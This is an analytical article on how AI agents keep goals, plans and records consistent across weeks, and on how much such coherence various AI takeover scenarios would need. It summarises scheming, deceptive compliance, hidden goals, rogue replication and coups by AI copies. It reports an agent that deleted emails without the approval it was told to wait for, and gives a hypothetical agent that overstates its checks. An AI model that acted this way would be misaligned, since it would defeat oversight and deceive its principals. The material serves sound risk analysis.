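# Sustained Strategic Coherence of AI Agents over Weeks and across Sessions

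## What it means for an agent to stay coherent for weeks

Sustained strategic coherence is an AI agent's ability to keep its goal, plan and understanding of the situation consistent over weeks, through resets and interruptions, while adapting the plan to events. People do this routinely. A builder who returns to a site on Monday still remembers whose house it is, why the staircase was moved and which pipe Friday's shift left open. Agents built on language models start each stretch of work without such memories and have to recover the information from whatever earlier stretches left behind.

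Coherence over weeks matters beyond engineering because most scenarios in which AI systems take control, whether suddenly or gradually, assume agents that can pursue a goal for weeks or months. The best-known measures of AI capability test only a single attempt at a self-contained task. How well these tests predict performance on work lasting weeks depends largely on what happens to an agent's goals, plans and records when they no longer fit in the model's context window.

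### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model receives a text and produces a continuation. It retains nothing afterwards, so the next call starts from the same fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) and the text supplied with that call. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) explains that chatbots seem to remember earlier conversations because the application inserts summaries of selected earlier exchanges next to the new prompt, while the model itself stays the same.

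To make an agent, programmers put the model in a loop. The software that runs the loop is the harness, or scaffold. It sends the model a task and a list of tools; the model answers with an action, perhaps a command to run or a file to edit; the harness carries the action out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write each step as

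a = π(o, m, Q)

where a is the action, π the model's way of choosing, o the latest observation, m whatever the memory system has retrieved and Q the task specification. On the twelfth day of a project, anything the agent has to go on from the first day must arrive by one of these routes: in the task text, in retrieved memory, or as something still visible in the environment, such as a file it wrote then.

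*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" only for the model with its prompting. It treats the harness separately because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. For questions about weeks of work, it is more convenient to include the harness in the agent, since neither the model nor the harness keeps a project going alone.

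A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. User instructions, intermediate reasoning, tool results, failed attempts and partial progress all accumulate in this window (*CompAct-Bench*, 2026). Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 and one million tokens on tasks that take hours. A single run of some of these tasks produces several hundred thousand tokens, so three weeks of work would overflow even the larger window many times.

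The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long working context with a shorter summary. Salle and colleagues report that most harnesses start it when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. *RECAP* (2026) reproduces the instruction that its harness sends at that point. The model must stop work and write a summary "for another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress and key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any critical data. The harness then keeps the original task prompt, the summary and the most recent action with its result, and deletes the rest. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the summary replaced the whole history, including the task prompt, so the user's rules stayed in the context only if the summary restated them. The formula above treats Q as a constant, but in a harness of this kind the agent can lose Q too. Whatever compaction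 discards no longer reaches the model at any later step of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

In a context reset, the harness goes further, clearing the window completely and starting again from saved material only. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a March 2026 post on harness design that compaction preserves continuity, while a reset gives the agent a clean slate but makes it depend entirely on the quality of what the previous agent wrote down.

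An agent stores what it writes down in external memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the model that survive a reset. Hu and colleagues describe three operations on such a store. Formation selects what to save from recent events, evolution merges it with what is already there (removing duplicates, settling conflicts, dropping old entries), and retrieval fetches what is relevant to the present step. A fact will be missing from the context window if the agent never saved it, wrongly overwrote it or failed to look it up. Formation is difficult because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains, the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what comes next. One way to reduce the problem, described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, is to store a complete log of events outside the window and let the agent reread parts of it. The agent can then recover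 details it didn't choose to keep, provided something prompts it to look.

A session is one continuous period of work by an agent. When it ends, the agent loses any working context that wasn't saved. Anthropic's engineers also use "session" for the stored log. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a fixed start to success, failure or time-out, and it may span several sessions. Chen and colleagues complain, with some justification, that writers on memory don't distinguish sessions from episodes, so "long-term" sometimes means beyond the session and sometimes beyond the episode. A handoff is the transfer of goal, plan and state from one session to the next, or from one copy of an agent to another.

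### Four things that have to last

Suppose a small museum gives an agent three weeks to move its catalogue of 40,000 objects from an old database to a new one. The agent works in about twenty sessions and starts each by reading its notes. In the first session the registrar, who looks after the records, tells the agent that no entry may go on the public website until she has approved it.

An agent has to retain its goal across sessions, including any conditions on it. Suppose an agent is told to transfer a set of records and publish them once the registrar approves. In session 6 its context window fills up, and the harness replaces the contents with a summary that mentions the transfer and publication but omits the need for approval. In session 7 the agent publishes 9,000 entries, some of them with donors' home addresses. This doesn't look like a breakdown, because the agent's notes show it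 ahead of schedule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced violations from 30 to 13, so losing the text was only part of the problem.

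The model in that experiment, gpt-oss-120b, is fairly weak. Salle and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a programming task with three rules against cheating. The summary was still missing about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The objective survived, as did the agent's progress, because the agent could reread its files. An agent can't recover rules this way if they were given only once, in conversation. As a simple partial remedy, Wang and colleagues stored the constraints separately from the summary and attached them afterwards, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them. An agent can also depart from its goal gradually, which researchers call goal drift. For instance, the museum's agent might slowly come to treat passing an automatic format check as its goal.

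The plan must persist too, but under a different rule, because a good plan changes. In session 3 the agent tries merging two fields for artists' names, finds that this breaks the links to old loan agreements, and decides to keep the fields separate. It records the decision but not the reason. In session 11 it comes across two nearly identical fields and merges them, as a newcomer would. Leth (2026), in *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, reports a real case from work with a coding agent. Leth had banned a word from the interface of a food-journal app because it implied too much certainty, removed it everywhere, and forgot to write down the ban. A few weeks later the word reappeared in new text that would seem reasonable to anyone who didn't know about the ban. Leth adds that after a couple of weeks nobody can tell a deliberately postponed task from a forgotten one.

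An agent can follow its plan closely and still lose coherence. In the second week, the museum decides to keep its loan records in a separate system, and the registrar leaves a message about it. The plan from session 2 still includes a stage for importing loans, and in sessions 12 to 15 the agent carries it out exactly. An observer who checked only whether the agent's actions matched its plan would find no fault, though the agent spent four days on work the museum no longer wanted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. An old summary may override fresh evidence simply because the retrieval system ranks it higher, or an agent may repeat a procedure that worked once in a situation it no longer fits.

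An agent that changes its plan in response to events or new evidence is adapting, but one that changes it when nothing except the content of its context window has changed has lost coherence. Keeping the same plan when the situation has changed is also a failure, because the plan exists to serve the goal. How often an agent should reconsider its plan is harder to settle in general. Chen and colleagues find that committing early helps an agent stay coherent but leaves it vulnerable to events the plan did not cover, whereas constant replanning uses more computation and sometimes loses the overall direction too. One experiment in their survey compared making a full plan and revising it on demand with reasoning afresh before every action. The tasks were well-defined data tasks, more orderly than work for a museum whose staff change their minds. The two approaches were about equally accurate,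 and the full plan used between a third and a half as many tokens.

Both of these depend on an accurate record of the world and of the agent's own past actions. At the end of session 9, the agent writes that it has checked 12,000 entries against the old database, when it has checked only a sample of 200 and meant to do the rest. The false statement carries over into every later session, where the agent has no reason to doubt it. Records also go out of date without anyone making an error. The registrar corrects 300 dates by hand in the new database, and the agent, working from its own earlier list, puts the old ones back.

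A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, recounts a case from Anthropic's tests with the video game Pokémon Red. Claude recorded a building's position incorrectly and, relying on that note, went in circles and repeatedly fell into the same trap. It got through after an offline review compared the notes with the raw log and corrected them. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that works for weeks therefore needs some way to retire information that is no longer true.

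Finally, the agent has to resume work correctly after an interruption. Suppose session 14 breaks off partway through importing 3,000 photographs. If the agent restarts the batch in session 15, the catalogue will contain duplicates; if it assumes the batch finished, some objects will have no pictures. The saved goal, plan and notes may not show how much was imported, because the interruption came between an action and the note about it, so the agent has to check the database. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with no memory of the previous shift. A third-party digest of that post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes two typical failures: the agent attempts too much at once and runs out of context with the work half done and undocumented, or it sees in a later session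 that much has been built and declares the whole project complete. Developers try to prevent the second failure by having the agent turn the request into a list of required features in the first session and save it to a file for later sessions.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) defines an agent as coherent if everything it does fits one picture of its goal and plan, which it may update as it works. Sustained strategic coherence also requires that this picture be true and remain usable after interruptions. An agent that acts in perfect accord with the false note from session 9 is coherent by the paper's definition but lacks sustained strategic coherence.

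Decision theorists call an agent coherent if its preferences are consistent, so that it does not, for example, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Staying coherent for weeks is a different property, since an agent with consistent preferences can still lose its notes.

### Steps, context length, memory and run length

In casual discussion, people often use four quantities as stand-ins for this ability, though none of them measures it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the first three, which are shown in the table below. The fourth is run length, which is how long an agent actually operates, in clock time, steps or tokens. The museum figures are illustrative.

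| Quantity | What it describes | In the museum project |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps (the task's horizon) | the task | several thousand actions |
| Context length | the model | one million tokens |
| Long-term memory | the whole system | notes, task list and event log |
| Run length | the agent's operation | three weeks by the clock, perhaps sixty hours of activity |

Task length, window size and long-term memory vary independently. A harness can carry a task of many steps through a short window by summarising heavily. A system with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank, and one that stores a user's preferences has long-term memory though it may never face a long task. Where the information is kept also affects how an agent fails. Chen and colleagues observe that when the whole history fits in the window, agents fail by using it poorly; when a harness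 extends one attempt beyond the window, information is lost at the boundary; and when material persists from task to task, it goes stale or interferes with new material. The museum project is a single episode, so it typically loses information at the boundary, but it lasts long enough for notes to go stale as well.

Run length is probably the most misleading of the four, because it is the most eye-catching. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep and wakes when an event or a timer triggers it. Ding and colleagues accordingly define such agents by the persistence of their stored state, whether or not they run every second. Run length also differs from the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an agent can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. An agent that wakes every night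 for a year to confirm that a backup has finished has a run length of a year, but it could do the job without remembering the night before.

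## What takeover and gradual-control scenarios require of an agent

An attempt to take control of a company or a country, unlike a nightly backup check, presumably requires an agent to remember what it has already done, and writers on AI risk have often taken this for granted. Their scenarios show which abilities an outcome would require if it came about in a particular way, but not how likely that is. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), calls the story told there very unlikely to happen in its exact form.

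What a scenario requires depends on who has to keep which goal, for how long, and through what interruptions. A context reset clears the working context but leaves the model's weights and saved notes intact. Further training changes the weights, and perhaps the goal, but not the notes. When a developer replaces a model with a successor, the weights are new, and only what exists outside the old model is certain to carry over. The older scenarios are mostly about training and successors, whereas people who run agents today worry more about context resets.

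### Scenarios with a patient agent

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) analyses "schemers", models that perform well in training to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. A schemer must know that it is a model in training, care about what happens after the "episode", and conclude that performing well now is the best route to power. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period whose consequences training rewards or penalises, rather than one complete attempt at a task. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation would be a schemer, if developers trained it on varied, long tasks using the usual methods of 2023.

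The schemer has to keep its goal until nobody can change that goal, which may take longer than one model's working life. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 has a private goal but cannot get past its developer's security, and the first chance to escape will come two years later, with GPT-8. Even if the goal survives GPT-6's own training, good behaviour gains GPT-6 nothing unless GPT-8 shares the goal or gives GPT-6 some of what it wants in return. To ensure that, GPT-6 would need to influence the training of GPT-7, and GPT-7 that of GPT-8, while people monitor both. The goal must also cover a long enough period. A model that wants gold coins over the next six months has no reason to wait for an opportunity a year away.

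Cotra's story fits into one model generation and moves faster. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do scientific research and deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. In training, Alex learns to do whatever earns approval, which sometimes means deceiving the people who evaluate it. After deployment, the copies speed up research so much that decades of innovation happen in months. People lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control eventually becomes the most rewarding thing for Alex to do. The story assumes long-range planning, since Magma deliberately trains for it. Cotra adds that if Magma catches Alex in a premature attempt and penalises it, training will favour a version of Alex that waits longer, until it is likely to succeed.

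In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, one model passes its goals to the next. A company leaves its research to many copies of a model called Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. In the darker of two endings, Agent-5 wins the government's trust, and the AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030, about three years after Agent-4 appeared. In the other ending, the company grows suspicious and cuts the Agent-4 copies off from their shared memory, forcing them to communicate in ordinary text. *AI 2027* in effect treats shared memory as something the copies need in order to conspire.

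### Scenarios without a single plotter

In 2024, the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents operate outside human control, acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. Their goal of continuing to run and multiply is simple, but they have to pursue it indefinitely, despite losing individual machines and having no owner to restart agents that get stuck. Much of the work is repeatedly earning money and buying more computing power. An agent can begin each round by checking what it owns and what is running. A population could probably grow this way with little strategy, as long as its members recover reliably from interruptions.

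The two parts of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) make very different demands on agents. In part I, people use machine learning to pursue what is easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, instead of what they care about. As the optimisation gets stronger, the measure diverges from the real aim. For instance, automated law enforcement may lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. People correct the worst cases until the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for them to understand. No AI system in this scenario has to seek power or remember anything beyond its own task. The goal persists because institutions keep measuring and rewarding the same things.

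Part II adds influence-seeking systems that training happened to produce. At first they gain influence by being useful. They turn against people once society can no longer recover from a simultaneous failure of its automated systems, perhaps during a war or after a natural disaster, because good behaviour then no longer helps them. Christiano allows that the reasoning behind this may be spread across an economy of interacting agents. Each system needs a lasting tendency to seek influence and the ability to notice that its circumstances have changed. They don't need a common plan, because the crisis determines when they act.

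*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that does not require even this tendency. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they depended on people's participation. Around 60 per cent of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, funded mostly by earnings, makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI systems can do the work better or more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't. Wages disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its voters. Remedies may only move the problem. If the state hands out the profits of AI, for example, citizens rely on it for income even though it no longer needs their taxes.

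Nobody has to intend this result, and Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that it needs no deliberate scheme by AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual accounts, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenario can still happen however many agents forget what they were doing, but perhaps not if AI development halts for a long time.

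### Why building up power takes coherence

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists "agentic planning" among the premises of the argument for risk. A system with this property makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. This definition includes every ability that makes up sustained strategic coherence except the ability to resume work after an interruption.

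The premise seems reasonable because an agent usually has to build up power in stages. Suppose an agent that handles purchasing for a firm wants control of the firm's budget. It has to do good work for several months, get a wider role, gain the finance department's trust and only then use its position. Each stage builds on the earlier ones, so the agent has to know what it has already achieved. If it moves too early, the firm may permanently withdraw its permissions, and the risk of making such an irreversible mistake grows with each step.

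Hiding a goal makes it harder to pursue across sessions. The museum's agent could write its plan in a file for the next session and ask the registrar if the file was unclear. An agent with a hidden goal can't ask, and people may read its file. What it does in its thirtieth session also has to fit what it told people in its third. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to its present behaviour and keep checking whether its opportunity has come, while an honest model can spend that effort on the task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues say in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) that scheming becomes considerably more dangerous when a model can follow a deceptive goal coherently over a long period.

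Evidence that agents stop pursuing a plan coherently after a few days would count against every kind of takeover only if the agent had to store its goal, needed weeks to acquire power, and worked alone. Each of these assumptions can be false.

### Goals in the weights and goals in memory

An agent can keep a goal across sessions without remembering it. In the formula a = π(o, m, Q), π is the model's way of choosing, which training determines, and m is the retrieved memory. If training has built a goal into π, the agent has that goal in every session, even when m is empty.

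A context reset does not threaten such a model's goal, but further training does. Carlsmith illustrates this with a long-lived altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist might hope that if they try hard, the machine will improve only their skill and leave their values alone. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks the altruist could well end up loving neat bricks, because skills and values may be too entangled for training to change only one of them.

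A hidden goal may also change during training. A model that behaves well only to gain power later behaves the same whether it wants that power to make paperclips or staples, so training does not favor one goal over the other. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Katja Grace, considers it a real difficulty for the idea that a model can protect its goal by performing well.

A goal stored in an agent's notes survives training, and a successor model can read it. But a careless summary can delete the goal, as happened to the instruction to wait in Wang and colleagues' email experiment, and anyone with access to the notes can discover it. A hidden goal is therefore safer in the weights, provided that developers don't train it away.

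Even so, the weights supply the agent's goal but not its recent history. How much that matters depends on the plan. An agent can work out a plan like "behave well until a good opportunity comes" afresh in every session from its goal and surroundings, without notes. Most of what Carlsmith's schemer does during training follows this kind of plan. The purchasing agent, however, can't infer from its goal of controlling the budget what it promised the finance department last month.

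Working out the same plan afresh in each session is also harder than it looks. An honest model can behave well out of habit, but a schemer has to calculate whether good behaviour serves its goals and stop behaving well when it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks this may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks themselves. His example is AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, which would have to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term bid for power than it needs to be to win. A model that does this calculation in thousands of separate sessions may sometimes get it wrong, and people may notice.

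Some dangerous motives last only as long as a single task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's May 2026 work on "rogue deployments", in which agents inside an AI company might start running copies that the company hasn't authorised. It traces a possible motive to training that rewards models for solving, or appearing to solve, the problem in front of them by any means available. Such a motive returns with the next hard task, so it could lead to many separate incidents, but they wouldn't form a campaign unless something connected them.

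### Takeovers that last only days

A takeover might also happen too quickly for the agent's forgetting to matter. Cotra argues that a swift and decisive coup would be the best option for Alex, her hypothetical AI, because people would have no time to penalise the steps leading up to it. The agent's goal could be short-term as well. Carlsmith observes that a model trained on month-long episodes, and interested only in its reward, has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increases its reward within the month.

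The difficulty of staying coherent depends more on the number of dependent steps and context resets than on clock time, and a fast agent gets through more of both in a day. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second fills a one-million-token context window in under three hours, and would fill about seventeen over a weekend. Cotra imagines much faster agents, able to read thousands of pages in a few minutes. Large numbers of copies working in parallel can finish sooner still, except where one step has to wait for the result of another or for a person to answer a letter.

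Alex's campaign can also be short because Magma has already done the slow work of accumulating power. By the time of the coup, Magma has put Alex in charge of research, connected it to the internet and filled a data centre with its copies. Magma did this for profit, and Alex didn't have to plan it. When people hand over authority for their own reasons, an agent needs coherence only for the final stage. Otherwise it has to earn or seize its position, which again takes weeks or months. The strength of the objection therefore depends less on how fast AI systems are than on how much authority people have already given them.

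### Copies, people and institutions that carry the plan

Copies of one model share its weights, so they share any goal that training built in, without having to communicate. Carlsmith extends the point to successors and competitors. GPT-6's values might well be closer to those of GPT-8, or of another company's model trained in a similar way, than to those of a given human. GPT-6 might then help GPT-8 without any deal. Deals between models with different values look harder, because GPT-6 would have to trust a successor that doesn't exist yet and could later keep all the gains for itself. Carlsmith takes such deals seriously as a possibility but thinks some writers assume too quickly that they would work.

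To carry out one plan, a thousand copies that agree on a goal still need a record of who is doing what, and every handoff between copies can lose information, just as a handoff between sessions can. A working copy can take over from one that is stuck, but copies also share the same weaknesses, and a false entry in the common record is likely to mislead all of them. Coherence is therefore needed from the group and its records rather than from a single agent. Cotra mentions a more radical division of labour, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many models plan together although none of them plans well outside a narrow field. Cotra accepts that this is possible, but expects Magma's training method to produce models that can plan by themselves.

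A person can also keep a long-term plan going for an AI that has no long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. This person asks an AI for a plan and then, as events unfold, for each next step. The AI cares only about being rewarded for its current answer, but as long as the person can recognise a good next step, the two of them pursue a goal that lies a year away. Carlsmith remarks that it might be best to think of such an AI as a succession of short-lived agents.

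Carlsmith presents this as a comparatively safe way to use AI, and it may be. But a person who wants power could use the same arrangement, keeping the plan and relying on agents that forget everything overnight. That would be a takeover by a person using AI. For AI systems themselves to end up in control, their helpers would have to work for a goal that they don't know about or don't mind, and each additional helper might object.

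Institutions can carry out plans that outlast any individual's memory. A railway company can spend forty years building a network although nobody who started the work is there at the end, because each newcomer learns what to do from its files, budgets and job descriptions. Automated institutions could work in the same way. *What failure looks like* includes a bloodless version of its part II scenario, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders had come to depend on a system with many parts, and no single part needed to have planned their loss of control.

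In gradual disempowerment, AI agents have no takeover plan to maintain, but the scenario still needs them to be coherent over long periods, as a skill that employers pay for and direct towards their own goals. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI systems become competitive with people in almost all of society's functions, including decisions about investments and supply chains. Much of this work goes on for weeks and involves the same suppliers, customers and colleagues throughout. If agents can't do it without constant correction, firms have good reason to keep people in these jobs, and the people keep the influence that comes with them. Gradual disempowerment can begin before agents have this skill. Kulveit and colleagues note that automated systems already make some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and a recommendation algorithm doesn't have to maintain a plan.

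### How much coherence each scenario needs

In the table below, "full" means a single agent must sustain strategic coherence on its own. "Partial" means the agent needs some of the necessary abilities, while its weights, other copies, people or institutions supply the rest. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Scenario | What has to last, and where | For how long | Through what | Coherence needed in one agent |
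|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming (Carlsmith) | A hidden goal, in one model or a line of models | Until escape or takeover | Further training, successors | Partial while it waits; full if it must build up power alone |
| Alex (Cotra) | Apparent good conduct, then a takeover, in very many copies | Months to a few years | Continued training | Partial |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4's aims, in its copies and its successor | About three years | Replacement, loss of shared memory | Partial |
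| Rogue replication (METR) | Survival and growth, in a population of agents | Indefinitely | Shutdowns, lost machines | Partial, mainly recovery |
| *What failure looks like*, part I | Measurable targets, in institutions | No fixed period | Attempts at reform | None |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | A tendency to seek influence, in many systems | Until a crisis | Tests, attempts at suppression | Partial, mainly a stable tendency |
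| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Competitive incentives, in markets and states | No fixed period | Attempts at reform | None to begin with; later, as a job skill |

Only a lone agent that has to build up its own power needs full coherence. Such an agent appears in just one branch of one scenario here, though it is probably what many people picture when they hear of an AI takeover. Reports of agents breaking down in long runs are therefore considerable evidence against takeover by a lone agent, weaker evidence against takeover by Cotra's copies, which could replace one another, and very weak evidence against part I of Christiano's story. An agent that stays coherent for a month has an ability that several of these scenarios require, but its coherence doesn't show whether it has a goal of its own.

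### Official lists of dangerous capabilities

Most government and AI company lists of abilities to watch for include autonomy in some form. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation.

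The companies' frameworks differ in how directly they address long plans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction. It is a research category, like autonomous replication. OpenAI set formal risk thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework address loss of control through "instrumental reasoning", focusing on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act covertly enough, to undermine human control. These abilities are close to what Carlsmith's schemer needs while it waits, but they have less to do with the record-keeping that a long campaign would require.

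PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden groups of rogue replicating agents. METR considered a dedicated threshold for rogue replication but gave it low priority, choosing to concentrate on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. That choice is sensible if the same abilities matter in several scenarios, as the table suggests, but it leaves open whether to measure the autonomy of single agents or of groups. A group with good shared records might complete a plan that each agent would lose track of alone, so a developer who tests one agent at a time could find too little autonomy to worry about and miss the case that Cotra describes.

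## Mathematical models of how long runs fail and recover

Whether an agent can carry out a plan over weeks depends on how often it makes errors and what happens after them. The simplest model treats a run as a chain of steps. If the agent gets each step right independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has about an even chance of completing 690. If the museum's catalogue took 3,000 actions, this better agent would finish it about one time in twenty.

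People usually cite this arithmetic as grounds for pessimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it also works the other way. The number of steps H at which success falls to a level s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

so raising p from 99 to 99.5 per cent, which would barely show on a test of single steps, doubles the 50 per cent length from 69 steps to 138.

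### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counts time instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task however far it has got. The minutes are human working time, as with time horizons. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as radioactivity does with time, and each agent has a half-life H, the length at which it succeeds half the time:

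S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a half-life of H completes half of tasks of length H, but only 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, of tasks of length 5H. For an 80 per cent chance of success, a task can be no longer than about 0.32H, and for 99 per cent, no longer than about H/70. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing a job that would take a person three weeks, the agent would need a half-life of about four years.

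Ord drew the constant-hazard curve through METR's results on software and research tasks. It matched them roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, though Ord ran no formal test. The 80 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, was 0.25 of its 50 per cent horizon, not far from the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Across models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, rather than the predicted three or so.

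In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis based on the Weibull curve,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

in which the hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. With that value an agent succeeds on 16 per cent of tasks of length 5H, not 3 per cent, but its 80 per cent horizon shrinks to 0.15H. Predictions for very high reliability remain wide open. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99 per cent horizon is twenty times as long.

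The data don't establish Ord's conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to that figure predicts 4 per cent success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent manages 25 per cent, with nearly all its successes on the easier tasks. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord had warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the METR and Weibull types can't even rule out a rising hazard.

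Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. Under a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If double successes are more common than single successes on the task twice as long, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. The newer set gave less clear results, and the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

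Zhao has to assume, among other things, that separate runs are independent and that a long task begins like a short one. Without the second assumption, the same result could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Deciding between these readings would require running agents on one task cut to several lengths. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether long-task reliability has any general predictive theory.

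### Adding recovery

None of these formulas has a term for repair. That may be acceptable for a twenty-minute task, but over three weeks an agent will almost certainly make errors, and it has time to find them. Suppose the museum's agent imports a batch of records with day and month swapped, notices the next morning that some objects date from month 23, and runs the import again. Under the step model, the project still counts as having failed on the first evening, even though the agent fixed the error.

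In METR's data, according to Ord, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those that took twelve hours. If the hazard rate were constant, they would have completed only 0.4 per cent of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, an arithmetical error that understates the gap.) The slower decline may mean that people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, although a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar curve.

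The smallest model with repair has two states, on track and off track. Each day an agent that is on track leaves it with probability q, and one that is off track returns with probability r. Take q to be 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. If agents never recover, 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent, are still on track after 21 days. If they recover with a 50 per cent chance each day, the share on track settles where departures balance returns. Writing A for that share,

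A × q = (1 − A) × r, so A = r / (q + r) = 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 91 per cent

The share gets close to this level within a week. About two-thirds of the runs still go off track at least once in 21 days, but they stay off track for only two days on average.

| Daily chance of leaving the track | Daily chance of recovery | Daily chance of an irrecoverable error | On track after 21 days | On track after 90 days |
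|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 34% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 59% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 68% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 74% | 37% |

Even a 10 per cent daily chance of recovery helps a three-week project more than halving the error rate does, and over 90 days the difference is very large. An agent that errs fairly often can therefore work for months if it can undo its errors.

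The last row adds a 1 per cent daily chance of an error that nobody can undo. After 90 days, about 40 per cent of the runs (0.99⁹⁰) have avoided such an error, though a few of those are temporarily off track. Only making these fatal errors less frequent can raise that share, since better recovery doesn't help with errors that can't be undone.

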